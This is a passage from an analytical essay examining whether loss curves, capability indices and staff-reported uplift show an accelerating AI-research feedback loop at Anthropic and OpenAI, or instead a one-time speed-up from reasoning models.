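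If pretraining was merely late, it is fairer to compare the recent rate with the average over the whole period. By METR's two lines, the loss fell by roughly 0.19 over the four years to November 2026, or about 0.05 a year. The recent rate is about three times that average, not seven times. That difference still needs explaining, but we would expect a company that catches up on two years of work in nine months to exceed its long-run average. gw argues only that METR should have considered this explanation, and doesn't claim to have proved it.

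The data also have problems. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for changes in how its models divide text into tokens. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

The strongest reason not to read the loss as overall progress is that broader measures, Epoch AI's index and a similar one from METR, did not start rising faster when OpenAI's loss started falling faster. In a note of December 5, METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, and that OpenAI's models have relied on this to varying degrees. If so, two models can have similar losses and very different abilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about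 the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning and presents Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. According to METR, Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had levelled off. This supports gw's explanation, because if AI assistance were the main cause of the sharp break at OpenAI, one would expect a similar break at Anthropic, where staff report very large gains from AI.

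Discoveries made outside AI companies could show an acceleration without relying on the companies' private data. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had made them more frequent. No AI company can redact these records, but they are only an indirect check on AI research. Discoveries may become more frequent because more people are searching with AI, even if each search is no more productive. Proofs and security flaws are also much easier to test than training methods. And AI companies usually keep better training methods secret, so the public record is missing the discoveries that matter most for the feedback loop.

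### Whether the doubled pace comes from a loop

Cotra thinks the acceleration at Anthropic could soon compound, and she calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That requires the pace to keep rising, but research can instead double in speed once, for a reason that doesn't repeat, and then stay at that speed.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, makes the best case for a one-time gain. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents, which were still poor. Anthropic's scores also began to rise about twice as fast, but not until late 2025. Each company's pace has doubled only once, whereas one might expect the leading companies to speed up repeatedly if each advance in AI hastened the next. Anthropic's doubling may simply be the gain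 from reasoning models, arriving later.

Other data fit this account. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models. The industry's best score can also start rising faster even if no company speeds up, because a company that was already improving faster takes the lead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes the same effect in revenue. Annual growth in the leading companies' combined revenue rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annualized 8-fold in early 2026, largely because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, became a bigger part of the total.

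The timing makes it harder to attribute the acceleration mainly to AI. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster in October 2025. The following month, even its heavy users reported a median uplift of only 2, which by Greenblatt's formula makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. Something else must have caused most of the early acceleration, as METR agrees. If AI now accounts for 80% of the acceleration and the pace has stayed about the same, the other causes must have faded at roughly the rate at which AI's help grew. They could have faded because the gains from expanding reinforcement learning should shrink as it takes up more of the training budget. But it would be a coincidence for the two rates to match, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that might explain it.

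Supporters of the loop could answer that the pace has not stayed the same, and one year of data can't refute them. Suppose Anthropic's pace rose steadily from 1.4 to 2.4 times its old rate over the year, instead of jumping to 1.9 and staying there. Both paths end at the same score, and halfway through they differ by only about 2 points on Anthropic's index. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found pairs of models with the same date, probably versions of one model, whose scores differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points. Noise could therefore easily hide a real upward bend.

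dprkay also found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, matches the data quite well. This mixes the two explanations. Mythos belongs to a larger class of models than Anthropic's earlier ones, which could account for the jump, and Anthropic's use of Mythos in its own research could account for some of the faster pace afterwards. However, dprkay would have expected a longer delay between the arrival of a model and its effect on the models that follow.

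The uplift that staff reported can also be compared with what a self-sustaining loop requires. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each point on the capability index must raise research productivity by about 15%, or by about 7% if algorithms improve much faster than their main estimate. dprkay puts Anthropic's recent pace at 29 points a year, or about 27 points between Opus 4.5 and October 2026. If uplift rose from 2 to 12 in that time, each point added about 7%. If it only doubled, each point added less than 3%. So even the most enthusiastic reports imply a gain per point that reaches only the lower threshold, assuming that a point means about the same on Anthropic's index as on Epoch AI's.

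Cotra's point that discoveries get harder could explain why uplift might rise rapidly while the pace of progress stays fairly constant, because researchers would need more and more help just to maintain the new speed. In that case, AI has so far only kept up with the growing difficulty. This feedback loop would be useful, but it would produce fast, steady progress rather than an explosion.

The public evidence is enough to conclude that AI makes Anthropic's research noticeably faster, by more than sceptics expected a year ago. This evidence fits a one-time gain with growing help from AI at least as well as it fits an accelerating feedback loop. METR saw more evidence than the public did and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which is a reason to take the loop seriously. But Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and the absence of bottlenecks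 would not by itself make progress accelerate.
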